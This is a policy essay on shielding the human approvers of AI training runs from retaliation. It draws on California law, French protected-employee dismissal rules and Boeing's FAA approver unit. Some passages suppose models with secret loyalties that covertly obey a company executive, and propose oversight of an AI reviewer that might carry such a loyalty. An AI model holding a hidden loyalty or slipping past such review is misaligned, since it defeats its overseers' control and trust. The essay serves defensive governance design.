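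In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report such dangers, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The paper also describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, weeks after the executive had raised concerns about child safety and a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. Concerns of that kind would rarely meet California's threshold, regardless of who raised them.

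### Reporting a danger and refusing to approve

All these laws mainly protect people who pass on information. An approver also needs protection for refusing to sign, which often happens because information is missing. In the hypothetical case of the dataset that nobody would fully document, the approver has doubts about where the data came from but no evidence of a danger that could kill 50 people, so Section 1107.1 would probably not protect the refusal.

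Subdivision (c) of section 1102.5 comes closest to a right to refuse. It protects employees who decline to take part in illegal activity, but signing off a badly documented dataset is not usually illegal. The subdivision also lacks the words "reasonable cause to believe", which appear in the parts about reporting, so an employee who refuses in good faith but turns out to be wrong may have no claim.

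SB 53 covers secret loyalties particularly poorly. The Institute for Law & AI points out that crimes a model commits on a human's orders fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large they are. It is also unclear whether a model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive is escaping the developer's control. An approver might therefore suspect the kind of tampering that the approval system exists to stop, and still not have a reportable danger under California law.

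An approver who refuses to sign can strengthen their legal position by giving a superior written reasons, which may count as a protected report. The company might then argue that it dismissed the approver for delaying work, but it would have to prove this to a high standard. A large developer could also write its sign-off rules into its published framework. If the rules concerned catastrophic risk, launching a run without the required signatures would presumably violate SB 53, and employees who refused to take part would have a claim under section 1102.5. Leaders could still change the framework, but SB 53 requires them to publish a justification for any material change. No court has tested this reading of how the provisions fit together.

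It would be simpler for the company to promise in approvers' contracts not to take adverse action against them for refusing a sign-off, even if the refusal turns out to be mistaken. It could make an exception for refusals in bad faith. California law does not require such a promise, but these provisions do not prevent one.

### How quickly the group grows

Consider an invented AI company with 3,000 staff. All the figures here are illustrative.

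| Who has protection | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| The head of oversight | 1 | 0.03% |
| Employees whose sign-off a run requires | 40 | 1.3% |
| Everyone whose work helps to prevent a serious incident | 600 | 20% |

Of the 40 approvers, 12 sign off on data, 12 on training code, 8 on the reward, and 8 on launching, continuing and releasing runs. A broad reading of California's wording also covers 150 people in information security, 200 engineers who keep training systems running and respond to alerts, 60 safety researchers, 90 people who handle misuse, policy and legal compliance, and 60 managers.

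A wide group can hide the pattern of dismissals that the protection is supposed to reveal. Suppose the company dismisses 3% of its staff in a normal year, or about one of the 40 and 18 of the 600. If dismissals were independent of each other, the company would dismiss three or more of the 40 in a single quarter only about once in 300 quarters, so a board committee would have good reason to ask questions if it happened. (Layoffs are not independent, which is one reason to look at them separately.) Three dismissals among the 600 in a quarter would be unremarkable, even if all three were approvers.

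The company might still have reason to protect more than the 40. The head of oversight relies on the approvers, who in turn rely on security staff and researchers, so those staff might need protection too. Extending this reasoning far enough would protect almost everyone. The company could stop sooner if approvers had the right to refuse to sign when they lack information. If leaders then intimidated the researchers into silence, the approvers could withhold their signatures until someone answered their questions. It seems reasonable to give the 40 strong protection from removal and the other 560 protection for reporting. The company could extend reporting protection to all 3,000 with little added burden, at least for reports made internally or in confidence to a regulator.

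### Hard cases

An engineer who merges data-pipeline code, adding finished changes to the version the company uses, is an approver if the run can't go ahead without that engineer's action. If the software merges automatically once two reviewers have signed, the reviewers are the approvers and the engineer who wrote the change is not. If a particular engineer has to merge the change and can decline, that engineer can stop a run and belongs in the group. This depends on the software's permissions rather than on a job description. California's definition is less helpful, because a company could describe the same job as keeping data moving, with no mention of risk.

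A contractor may do the same work as an employee with much less security, since the company can end the assignment without dismissing anyone. SB 53 protects only employees, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. Section 1102.5 also applies to some businesses that use workers supplied by another firm. Neither gives a contractor much to rely on when deciding whether to sign. The company should either reserve required sign-offs for employees or write equivalent protection into its agreement with the contractor and any agency, including limits on ending the assignment early.

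An employee on an employer-sponsored visa counts as an employee under both California laws, but has more to lose. Someone on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so winning a lawsuit two years later would come too late to help much. Excluding visa holders from the protected group would lose a lot of expertise and could invite discrimination claims. The company would do better to count delays to sponsorship or to a green card application as adverse action, and to keep the person employed during a dispute.

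Managers who also approve training runs can come under pressure and can put pressure on other approvers. US labour law generally does not protect managers who take collective action, but SB 53 does not exclude them. The company could protect managers' sign-off decisions as it does other approvers', while remaining free to remove them from management. It should not let managers approve runs they are responsible for, or rate the other approvers of those runs.

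An AI system that does the first review is not an employee, so no employment law protects it. In an afternoon, leaders who dislike its refusals can change its instructions, raise the threshold at which it flags a problem, or replace it with another model. If it examines 1,000 changes a week and people see only the 50 it flags, whoever sets the threshold has more influence over the run than any human reviewer.

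The company should therefore treat the AI reviewer as part of the training code. Any change to its model, instructions or threshold should need human sign-off, and the people who give that sign-off should be on the register. The company could let the reviewer block changes, but the reviewer's approval should not replace a required human signature, because it might have a secret loyalty. People should also examine a random sample of the changes it approves, and someone who does not control the reviewer should choose the sample.

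## Choosing the kind of protection and who rules on a dismissal

Once a company knows who its approvers are, it has to decide how hard they should be to remove. Protection can range from only a right to sue after dismissal to a requirement that the company get permission before dismissing an approver. What happens during the dispute matters a great deal, because a training run may finish within weeks or months. A ruling two years later can compensate the approver, but the model will already be in use.

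### Four strengths of protection

These are the usual arrangements, from weakest to strongest, though a contract could change most of the details.

| Protection | Who has to prove what | Time to a decision | The approver's role meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy after retaliation | The employee must first link the dismissal to a report or refusal | Often years | Lost, unless a court orders temporary relief |
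| Notice with written reasons | Nobody; the company only has to state its reasons | A fixed notice period, such as 30 days | Kept until the notice runs out, unless the company suspends the approver |
| For-cause protection | The company must prove a listed ground if the employee appeals | Months or years, usually after the dismissal | Usually lost during the appeal |
| Prior authorization | The company must persuade an outside body | Weeks or months, before the dismissal | Kept, unless the rules allow suspension |

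A remedy after retaliation costs the company little unless somebody sues. California's SB 53 provides a fairly strong remedy because it can place a heavy burden of proof on the company. But a leader who badly wants one tampered run approved may think a settlement two years later is worth paying.

Requiring notice with written reasons is weak protection on its own, because a company can comply by giving a poor reason. But it does commit the company to one explanation before anyone knows what the approver can prove. If an independent director also gets a copy, someone outside management sees every removal. Most of the dismissed immigration judges received emails that gave no reason anyone could check or dispute.

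For-cause protection requires the company to prove it had a valid reason for a dismissal. It works better against a false complaint about performance than against a layoff, which for-cause rules often accept as a valid reason. Someone who wins an appeal may also not get their work back. Jackler and Jaroch, the two immigration judges who won their first appeal, got their salaries back but not their cases.

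Prior authorization changes who benefits from delay. If an approver can only seek a remedy after retaliation, a slow process suits the company, which has already got rid of the approver. If the company needs permission first, the approver goes on signing or refusing to sign until the decision comes, so the company has a reason to file a complete request quickly. But a careless or dishonest approver stays on too. In Germany, an employer that wants to dismiss a works council member for serious misconduct needs the works council's consent, or a labour court order in its place. In France, a state official makes the decision.

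### How a French labour inspector decides

French employers need a labour inspector's permission to dismiss elected staff representatives, union delegates and several other groups. The labour ministry's manual for inspectors, the *Guide relatif aux décisions administratives* (Direction générale du travail, 2019), explains that representing colleagues exposes these employees to a greater risk of discrimination or wrongful removal. This reasoning is close to the case for protecting approvers.

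The employer first invites the employee to an interview, where it explains why it is considering dismissal and listens to the reply. If the ground is misconduct, it must send the invitation within two months of learning the facts, according to CMS's *Le chemin de croix du licenciement des salariés protégés*. If the employee sits on the works council, the employer must also consult the council. The employer then applies to the inspector.

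In a case of gross misconduct, the employer can suspend the employee at once. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 11 avril au 1 mai 2025* (2025), a union's legal bulletin, explains that the employer then has eight days to apply for permission to dismiss, although a short, justified delay does not automatically invalidate the procedure. An AI company would need a similar exception, since it can't leave an engineer with full access to its systems while it investigates a suspected theft of model weights.

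The inspector hears both sides, then checks whether the employer followed the required internal procedure and whether the stated ground is real and serious enough. If the job is disappearing, the inspector also checks whether the employer made a proper effort to find the employee another one. The last two checks are whether the dismissal is connected with the employee's work as a representative and whether the public interest weighs against it.

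The question about the employee's representative work goes further than ordinary for-cause protection. The labour ministry explained this in *Blocage administratif lors du licenciement pour inaptitude de salariés protégés*, its April 2026 reply to a member of parliament, Bernhardt. Even if an employee is medically unfit for the job, which is normally a valid ground, the inspector must refuse permission if the dismissal is also connected with the employee's representative role. One sign of such a connection is that the employee's health declined because the employer obstructed their representative work.

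Whoever rules on a dismissal at an AI company should similarly require the company to show both that the engineer's fault is real and that it would have dismissed someone who committed the same fault but had approved everything. Most engineers have missed a deadline or broken a minor rule at some point, so a leader looking for a real fault in someone who refused a dataset will probably find one.

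The inspector has two months to decide. Under the Labour Code article that French Business Law reproduces, failing to rule by then counts as a refusal, so an employer gains nothing if the inspector is overworked or afraid to rule. Either side can then appeal to the labour minister or go to an administrative court.

According to the legal publisher Gereso, a dismissal is void if the employer did not ask the inspector for permission or went ahead despite a refusal. The employee is then entitled to reinstatement, compensation or both.

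The protection is much weaker once the inspector has authorised the dismissal. Weidenfeld (2003), in *Le licenciement des « salariés protégés » dans l'œil du juge administratif*, studied 256 judgments by the administrative courts of Paris and Caen. Challenging the dismissal in court did not suspend it, and the cases that the Paris court decided between 1997 and 2001 were on average more than three years old. Weidenfeld suspects that winning after so long leads more often to compensation than to a return to work. An approver in that position would be little better off than one who could only sue after retaliation, so the initial decision on the dismissal has to be sound.

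### What the approval rates show

DARES's *Les licenciements de représentants du personnel en 2000* (2002), by the labour ministry's statistics office, gives the most detailed breakdown. (One table labels the 2000 figures as 1999, but the text and the regional table give the right year.) The Ministère du Travail's *L'inspection du travail en France en 2021-2022* (2024) and the Direction générale du travail's *L'inspection du travail en France en 2023* provide later totals.

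| Year | Requests or decisions | Share authorized | Share appealed to the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14,669 | 88% | 6% |
| 2021 | 24,601 | Not given | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 22,534 | Not given | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 17,229 | 83% | 6% |

The years are not strictly comparable. The ministry attributes the drop in 2023 partly to a reform that reduced the number of elected representatives and partly to a new computer system. The later totals may also include agreed departures and transfers between employers. Newer figures cover only parts of the system. According to the ministry's reply to Bernhardt, employers made 4,042 requests on grounds of medical unfitness in 2025, and inspectors authorized 87% of them. DREETS Occitanie's *L'action de l'inspection du travail en Occitanie en 2025* (2026) counts 1,984 decisions of all kinds in that region.

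Inspectors approved more than 80% of requests, but the results by ground suggest they were selective. In 2000, they authorized 92% of requests on economic grounds and 76% of the rest. They authorized 77% of requests that cited poor professional performance but only 63% of disciplinary ones, where an employer is most likely to be punishing someone. They also approved 91% of requests concerning representatives who belonged to no union, but 81% for members of the CGT, a large left-wing union. One would expect this pattern if inspectors were looking for retaliation, though the cases may have differed in other ways.

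The approval rate also omits dismissals that employers considered and then dropped. Suppose employers want to dismiss 100 protected people, 40 of them in retaliation. They drop 35 of the retaliatory dismissals because they expect to lose, and file requests for the other 65. The inspector refuses the five retaliatory requests and approves the rest. The approval rate is 92%, and the system has prevented all 40 retaliatory dismissals. The rate would also have been 92% if employers had filed all 100 requests and the inspector had wrongly approved 32 of the 40 retaliatory ones, so nobody can tell from the rate alone whether a system prevents retaliatory dismissals or permits most of them.

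Some representatives whose dismissals are approved have negotiated their own departure, according to the Ministère du Travail (2009), which analysed dismissals between 2002 and 2004. They prefer an economic ground because it does not question their competence and lets them claim unemployment benefit. In 1999, employers appealed 31% of refusals to the minister, while employees appealed only about 1.5% of authorizations. Many of the employees who did not appeal may have agreed to go, but others may have thought an appeal was hopeless or found another job.

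The same analysis reports a survey of staff representatives in workplaces with at least 50 employees. Only 7% thought their role protected their job, 12% thought it threatened it, and 80% thought it did neither. About a third said the role had held back their career. The survey missed anyone who had already lost their job, and people who feel no threat may not notice what is protecting them. Still, even under a strong rule on dismissal, employers can evidently penalize someone in other ways, such as through pay and promotion.

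An AI company could collect better evidence than France does. Whoever rules on dismissals could log every enquiry from managers, including those that never become a request, and compare the rate at which approvers leave with the rate for similar engineers who aren't approvers. With only 40 approvers, however, a clear pattern might take years to emerge.

### Why group layoffs are the hard case

A disciplinary case has one accused person and a set of facts to examine, but in a layoff the company accuses nobody. It says that it needs fewer people, then ranks its staff to decide who goes. To find retaliation, an outsider has to judge whether the cuts make business sense, whether the ranking criteria are fair, and whether managers applied them honestly. Even if the company really needs to cut 150 jobs, managers can still be dishonest in choosing which five approvers to include.

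French law relaxes the procedure when many protected employees are laid off together. If an economic layoff covers at least 25 of them, the inspector must let each one respond in writing, and in person if they ask, but does not have to hold the full inquiry. This makes sense for a factory closure, but at an AI company with 40 approvers, the same rule would give dismissals the least scrutiny when leaders removed most of the approvers at once.

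French employers seem to have noticed that it is easier to dismiss protected staff on economic grounds. In services and commerce between 2002 and 2004, they cited economic grounds for 35% of dismissals of protected staff but only 12% of other dismissals, according to the Ministère du Travail (2009). Of the employers who cited economic grounds for dismissing protected staff, 38% said that business was growing. Negotiated departures probably explain some of this. In industry, where layoffs more often affected whole groups, employers cited economic grounds about equally often for protected and other staff.

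In Weidenfeld's sample, the Paris court also annulled authorizations more often when the dismissal was on economic grounds (21 of the 46 that came before it) than when it was for misconduct or loss of trust (17 of 69). These numbers are small, and the annulled decisions are not typical, since only about 2% of inspectors' decisions in the court's area led to a judgment. Still, the figures suggest that inspectors made more mistakes where the employer's reasons were harder to check.

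One of Weidenfeld's cases shows how an economic dismissal can follow a failed disciplinary one. Sanyo's French calculator business first asked to dismiss a CGT member in 1985, alleging that the employee had falsified the forms representatives use to claim time for their duties. A criminal court later found the allegation true. The inspector authorized the dismissal in 1992, but a court annulled the authorization in 1995 because the inspector had not checked whether the dismissal was linked to the employee's new role as a representative. The company took the employee back that September and began a dismissal on economic grounds in November. The inspector refused to authorize it, but the minister overruled the refusal in 1996. In 2000, a court annulled the minister's decision too, noting that the company had forbidden the employee to leave their office.

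Simple statistics can help identify a suspicious layoff. Suppose the invented company with 3,000 staff lays off 150 people, or 5%. If approvers faced the same risk as everyone else, about two of the 40 would lose their jobs. Five or more would lose them in about one in 20 such layoffs, so that result would be unusual but prove little. Suppose also that only eight of the 40 had refused anything in the past year, and that five approvers were dismissed, all from those eight. If the company had picked five approvers at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 12,000. Real layoffs are never random, since whole teams may close, but the company would need to explain the pattern. This comparison requires knowing who refused what, so hiding the names of people who veto runs would make it harder.

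It may be simplest to leave approvers out of layoffs during their terms, unless the company closes or stops training models. In this example, the company would have to find about two other jobs to cut, out of 150. Some employees would resent the exemption, and a few might try to become approvers because they expect layoffs. If the company wants to include approvers, it should submit all their names in one request, with the ranking and the reasons for it, and should need permission before any of them leaves. It could carry out the other layoffs on schedule.

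Employers may benefit from such a review. The French administration also reviews companies' plans for large layoffs. A witness told a 2025 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that employees or others contest only 8% to 10% of those decisions and that courts annul around 1%. A company whose layoff was approved in advance faces less risk of litigation.

### Protecting the seat instead of the job

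Many companies would refuse to let outsiders decide whom they employ. Role tenure is less restrictive because it protects only a person's seat as an approver, for a fixed term of perhaps two years. The company can still dismiss that person on ordinary grounds. It needs an independent decision only to change the seat of someone who still works there, or to benefit from the vacancy when someone leaves.

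Changing a seat includes revoking the approver's credentials, narrowing what they review, and cutting off the documents they need. Otherwise a company could keep someone in the seat but leave them with nothing to review.

The rules would keep a departed approver's unresolved vetoes in force and the number of required signatures unchanged, so that the company doesn't benefit from a vacancy. Someone outside management would choose the successor. If an approver refused a dataset on Monday and the company dismissed them on Friday, the dataset would stay blocked, and the leader would not choose who examines it next.

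Role tenure also covers departures that dismissal rules cannot. In the hypothetical company whose approvers left one by one, two took a raise to join a product team. Nobody should have stopped them, but under role tenure the chief executive could not have filled their seats with allies. The same restriction would apply after resignations and most layoffs, so the independent body would not have to work out why each person left.

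However, a leader can still use dismissal to frighten the people who remain, as may have happened in the immigration courts. An approver who expects to lose their job after a veto may take little comfort in knowing that the veto will remain in force.

### Income and unvested shares

For many engineers at AI companies, the largest financial loss from dismissal would be shares rather than salary. These shares usually vest over several years, so employees come to own them gradually and lose the rest when they leave.

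A hypothetical approver earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million of shares due to vest over the next three years. If they are dismissed and take six months to find a similar job, they lose $200,000 in pay and $3 million in shares, minus whatever shares the new employer offers. Role tenure protects none of this. Severance of six months' salary would replace the lost pay but cover only about 6% of the total loss, so the approver would still have a strong reason to sign.

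The company could promise that an approver's shares will keep vesting on their original dates after a dismissal, so the approver gets them no earlier than if they had stayed. If the shares all vested at once instead, an approver who already wanted to leave could gain $3 million immediately by provoking a dismissal, perhaps with a few unreasonable vetoes. Keeping the original dates would still leave some incentive to provoke a dismissal, because the approver could collect a second income from a new employer.

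Such a promise needs an exception for serious misconduct, and the independent body should decide when that exception applies. If management decided, it could call a refusal to sign off a run insubordination and keep the shares. The promise should also cover approvers who resign because the company has cut their pay or taken away their work.

Employees of a private company may be able to sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a dismissed approver should have the same right to take part as current staff. Engineers have reason to want this in writing, because until 2024 OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public and said it had never used them.

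If the company dismissed one such approver in a normal year, the guarantee would cost it up to $3.2 million. That is small compared with the cost of a large training run, so it would not deter a determined leader. The guarantee is meant to let the approver refuse without risking their savings, while role tenure keeps the leader from gaining much by dismissing them. Neither protects against other losses, such as a work visa, a reputation, or the chance to work on the most advanced models, which some engineers may value more than the money.

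### Who should decide

A committee of the board could rule on a dismissal quickly and make management comply. It already has access to confidential information and needs no new law. But directors are part-time, get most of their information from executives, and may owe their seats to the chief executive. Even a board that opposes the chief executive can lose. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and replace most of the directors. A committee is a reasonable choice only if the chief executive can't appoint or remove its members.

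An outside arbitrator is a private judge whom the company and its approvers agree on in advance. The contract can set a short deadline for the ruling and require the arbitrator to keep trade secrets confidential. The main worry is that arbitrators who depend on the company for fees and future cases may favour it. An arbitrator who hears only one case also can't see a pattern, such as three earlier dismissals that year of approvers who had raised doubts.

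A regulator would be the judge most independent of the company's leaders, and France shows that officials can handle thousands of requests a year. But no US agency has this power over AI companies, and few labour officials could judge whether an engineer's objection to a reward function was sensible. Regulators also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a tampered model. In France, the labour minister can overrule the inspector, as happened in the Sanyo case, and changed or annulled 28% of the decisions that came up on appeal in 2000. The US government's treatment of its own immigration judges is also worrying.

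A standing panel of three arbitrators therefore seems the best choice for now, though no AI company is known to have one. The independent directors could choose one member, the approvers another, and those two members the third. All three would serve fixed terms and hear every case, so that they could notice patterns, and the company would pay their fees in advance. The panel could have 30 days to decide, and its silence would count as refusing the dismissal, as in France. It would send its decisions to the board committee and, if the law allowed, to a regulator.

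A private contract cannot do everything that French law does, because American courts are generally reluctant to make a company take back an employee under an individual contract. A company that ignored the panel might only have to pay damages. The contract should therefore have consequences for the training run as well as for the job. If the company removes an approver without permission, the approval software could reject any replacement's signature until the panel has ruled. Management must not be able to change that setting alone, or it could switch the rule off.

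## How protection worked for Boeing's thousand in-house approvers

AI companies have little experience with arrangements like these, but Boeing has run something similar for years. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, tests and finished aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides their raises. Congress has made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work, and Boeing has moved them away from the managers whose projects they check. In 2024 an expert panel reported that the move had helped, but managers could still punish approvers through pay and layoff rankings.

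### How the FAA delegates approvals

Congress has allowed regulators to delegate aviation approvals since the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. A rule change in 2005 let whole organizations apply for this authority, and Boeing first received it in 2009. Boeing's approvers, called unit members, make up its ODA unit. Some inspect aircraft in production, some approve designs or witness tests, and others do administrative work. While performing one of these functions, a member represents the FAA and must act independently of Boeing. The company must give members enough authority to do this work and keep their other duties from interfering with it.

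Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member Boeing proposes. The statute, published on GovInfo, requires the FAA to decide within 30 days and bars it from handing the decision back to the company. Candidates need technical knowledge, good moral character and no recent record of serious enforcement action. The FAA can let a company appoint someone conditionally while the agency considers the application. If it then rejects that person, it must review every decision they made in the meantime. An AI company could copy this rule for approvers who fill a vacancy at short notice.

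The FAA may also withdraw its approval of a member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal within the agency but not to a court. The statute doesn't limit Boeing's power to dismiss members or move them to other work, and it gives them no fixed term. The statute therefore makes it hard for a company to fill the group with compliant reviewers, but does much less to stop the company from removing independent ones.

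### What the law against interference covers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Some unit members had accused managers of interfering to limit safety testing while Boeing was developing the aircraft (Gates, 2024, *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*). The act added 49 U.S.C. 44742, which makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's approvals. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally for each violation, which is sensible because a manager may worry more about a modest personal fine than about a large one for the company.

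However, the section defines interference narrowly. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, it means "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was intended to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving the member other duties that conflict with the approval work. A supervisor who threatens a member would probably break the law, but a mediocre rating given politely months later would be much harder to catch, even though it could affect that member's next decision and those of colleagues who hear about it.

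A member must promptly report interference to an office that the company has designated. That office investigates, then sends the FAA a report that includes its findings, any action it took and any mitigating factors. The FAA may therefore first learn of a case from the company that the member is complaining about.

The FAA has added rules to make up for some of this. The FAA's *N 8100.17* (2022) requires companies to ask every unit member each year for anonymous feedback on interference, to find cases that nobody has reported. *N 8100.19* (2024) is meant to let members communicate freely with the agency, and it keeps in place an FAA team that reviews interference cases. The FAA planned to move most of these policies into the next version of its main order on delegation, which it issued in late 2025, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

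An AI company writing its own rule could send each report to the board committee and the standing arbitration panel at the same time as to management. It could also prohibit any adverse action against an approver because of a veto, including action a manager takes quietly.

### What Boeing changed and what the panel found

In an earlier settlement with the FAA, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to resolve two cases, which included allegations that it had set up the unit improperly and put undue pressure on members. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business units. The following year it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person who could advise and help members with any concern about their work.

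The 2020 act also required the FAA to appoint outside experts to examine companies with this authority. The panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with staff from Boeing and the FAA. They spoke to people at every level of Boeing, from line workers to a director.

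The panel concluded that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not remove them. Managers could still affect members' salaries and furlough (temporary layoff) rankings. Some members reported that their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for. The panel also saw a risk that members who raised concerns, or made decisions the company disliked, would have fewer chances to advance.

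Part of the reorganization had not been put into practice. Some of the engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. None of the written procedures the panel reviewed described how people should work under the new structure. Boeing also involved company supervisors with authority over the engineers' pay and careers in the annual audit of how well the engineers performed their FAA functions. The panel thought this could weaken the engineers' independence and recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing those supervisors from the audit.

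An AI company could easily make the same mistake. It might move its 40 approvers into a new oversight department but have the head of the training team keep writing their reviews, because the new department's manager has never seen their work. The company should therefore check who actually writes the approvers' reviews, sets their pay and assigns their work, rather than rely on the organization chart.

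Boeing opened Speak Up, its channel for confidential complaints, in 2019. Employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity, and most preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel also found that managers might have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report. In an April 2024 memo, SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, said that scepticism about anonymity persisted among its members. The union had proposed running a reporting programme jointly with Boeing and was waiting for an answer.

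The panel asked Boeing for data on whether these measures protected members, and Boeing provided none. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring how well the measures worked. This is a serious gap, because a company with more than 1,000 approvers could have measured a lot.

The unit was also losing experienced staff for reasons that may have had little to do with retaliation. Senior people had retired or left during the pandemic, and interviewees worried that Boeing was not replacing the experienced people who were leaving. Boeing had tried incentive pay and other measures to keep people, but the panel heard that these were neither effective nor timely. A company's group of approvers can therefore become weaker even if no manager intends it.

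Some decisions were overruled even when unit members stood by them. FAA staff described cases in which their own managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA team overseeing the company, without consulting either. A regulator's involvement doesn't help much if the company can bypass the people who know the case. At an AI company, anyone who can overrule a veto should have to hear from the approver first.

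The panel also found a drawback to the rules on interference. Some employees outside the unit hesitated to discuss compliance with its members, and people sometimes saw a heated technical argument as interference. A rule against anything resembling pressure might make this worse. An AI company would be safer prohibiting specific harms, such as a lower rating or an unrequested transfer, and leaving engineers free to argue about whether a dataset is acceptable.

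The panel drew all this evidence from documents, surveys and interviews, and did not estimate how many approvers had suffered retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The report is therefore much better evidence of how retaliation could still happen than of how often it did. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024) and began tracking whether Boeing and the agency carried them out.

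### Two engineers and their performance reviews

The best-documented individual case began in 2022. According to SPEEA (2024), two engineers in the unit were checking an analysis of onboard computer networks on the 777 and 787. They insisted that Boeing redo it with different assumptions to follow FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After nearly six months of argument, the FAA backed the engineers and Boeing redid the analysis.

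Both engineers received identical negative evaluations at their next performance reviews, in mid-2023. Boeing uses these evaluations to determine raises, promotions and the risk of layoff. According to the union, the engineers' manager admitted giving them low ratings at the request of managers on the two aircraft programmes, who had lost the argument over the analysis. One engineer left the company. The other complained through Speak Up, and Boeing closed the case, saying it met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation.

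Boeing denies retaliating. It told Fortune (2024) that its investigators had reviewed extensive documentation, interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The union's executive director, Ray Goforth, asked why, in that case, Boeing was withholding the report it had sent to the FAA. Boeing told Gates that such investigations are usually confidential and that it normally gave the reports only to the FAA.

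The engineers' technical case may also have been less clear than the union suggests. SPEEA calls the guidance new, but Gates reports that the FAA had updated it in 2013 and that such guidance is not mandatory. A manager could have honestly believed that the engineers were demanding unnecessary work, but that would not justify lowering their ratings after the FAA had agreed with them. If the manager made the admission the union describes, it is hard to see the reviews as ordinary performance assessments.

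In April 2024 SPEEA filed a charge asking the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law at most private companies, to make Boeing hand over the report. The docket, NLRB's *The Boeing Company* (2024), listed the charge as still open in October. The FAA said in April that it was investigating the allegations. Neither agency appears to have announced an outcome since.

The engineers got the analysis redone, so the system worked for the aircraft. If the union's account is right, the system failed to protect the engineers, and others in the unit could see what had happened to them. A tougher rule against dismissal would not have helped them, because Boeing dismissed neither engineer.

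### A fine for pressure on a unit member

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned production quality, including some connected to the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards.

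The case shows that schedule pressure persisted after the reorganization, but a member could identify a problem and the FAA could find out about the pressure. The agency did not disclose whether the member later signed or how much of the fine was for this incident. It also did not announce a personal penalty for the employee.

Boeing paid the full $3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only when Reuters reported it that September, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. The FAA had imposed the maximum the law allowed. Quartz's *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an investigation into Boeing, argued that the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. This seems right, since the whole fine is slightly less than the $3.2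 million in pay and shares that a single approver could lose in the earlier example of an AI company.

The FAA has meanwhile been returning authority to Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of these certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July 2026. This finding is encouraging about the quality of the aircraft, but it is little evidence of how managers treat members who refuse to sign off.

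The Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of aircraft makers and their suppliers in November 2026. The audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. That month, Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that Boeing was preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its commercial workforce, through layoffs and by not replacing people who leave, and planned to notify laid-off staff in December. Boeing's engineers can appeal the retention ratings that help determine who is laid off, but SPEEA's *Spotlite* (2024) told them they had only 30 days to do so.

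Boeing or the FAA could use these cuts to check the panel's concern about layoff rankings by comparing the rankings of members who had recently refused an approval with those of similar members who had not. Neither has announced a plan to do this.

### How to measure retaliation

A company can look for retaliation by comparing what happens to approvers who veto something with what happens to those who don't. Suppose 40 of the 440 engineers who review training runs veto something over a year. If 10% of engineers normally leave each year, the company would expect to lose about four of those 40.

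Even if nobody retaliates, the number who leave will vary from year to year. Researchers usually treat a result as notable if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. By this standard, the company would need to see at least eight departures among the 40. If retaliation doubled the departure rate to 20%, an average of eight would leave each year, but in many years the number would be lower. The company would detect the doubling only 56% of the time if it knew the normal rate exactly, and a little less often if it had to estimate that rate from the other 400.

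The 5% threshold is a convention, and a company could choose another. This table shows the trade-off for the 40 engineers, assuming that each decides independently whether to leave.

| Departures that trigger an inquiry | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21% | 84% |
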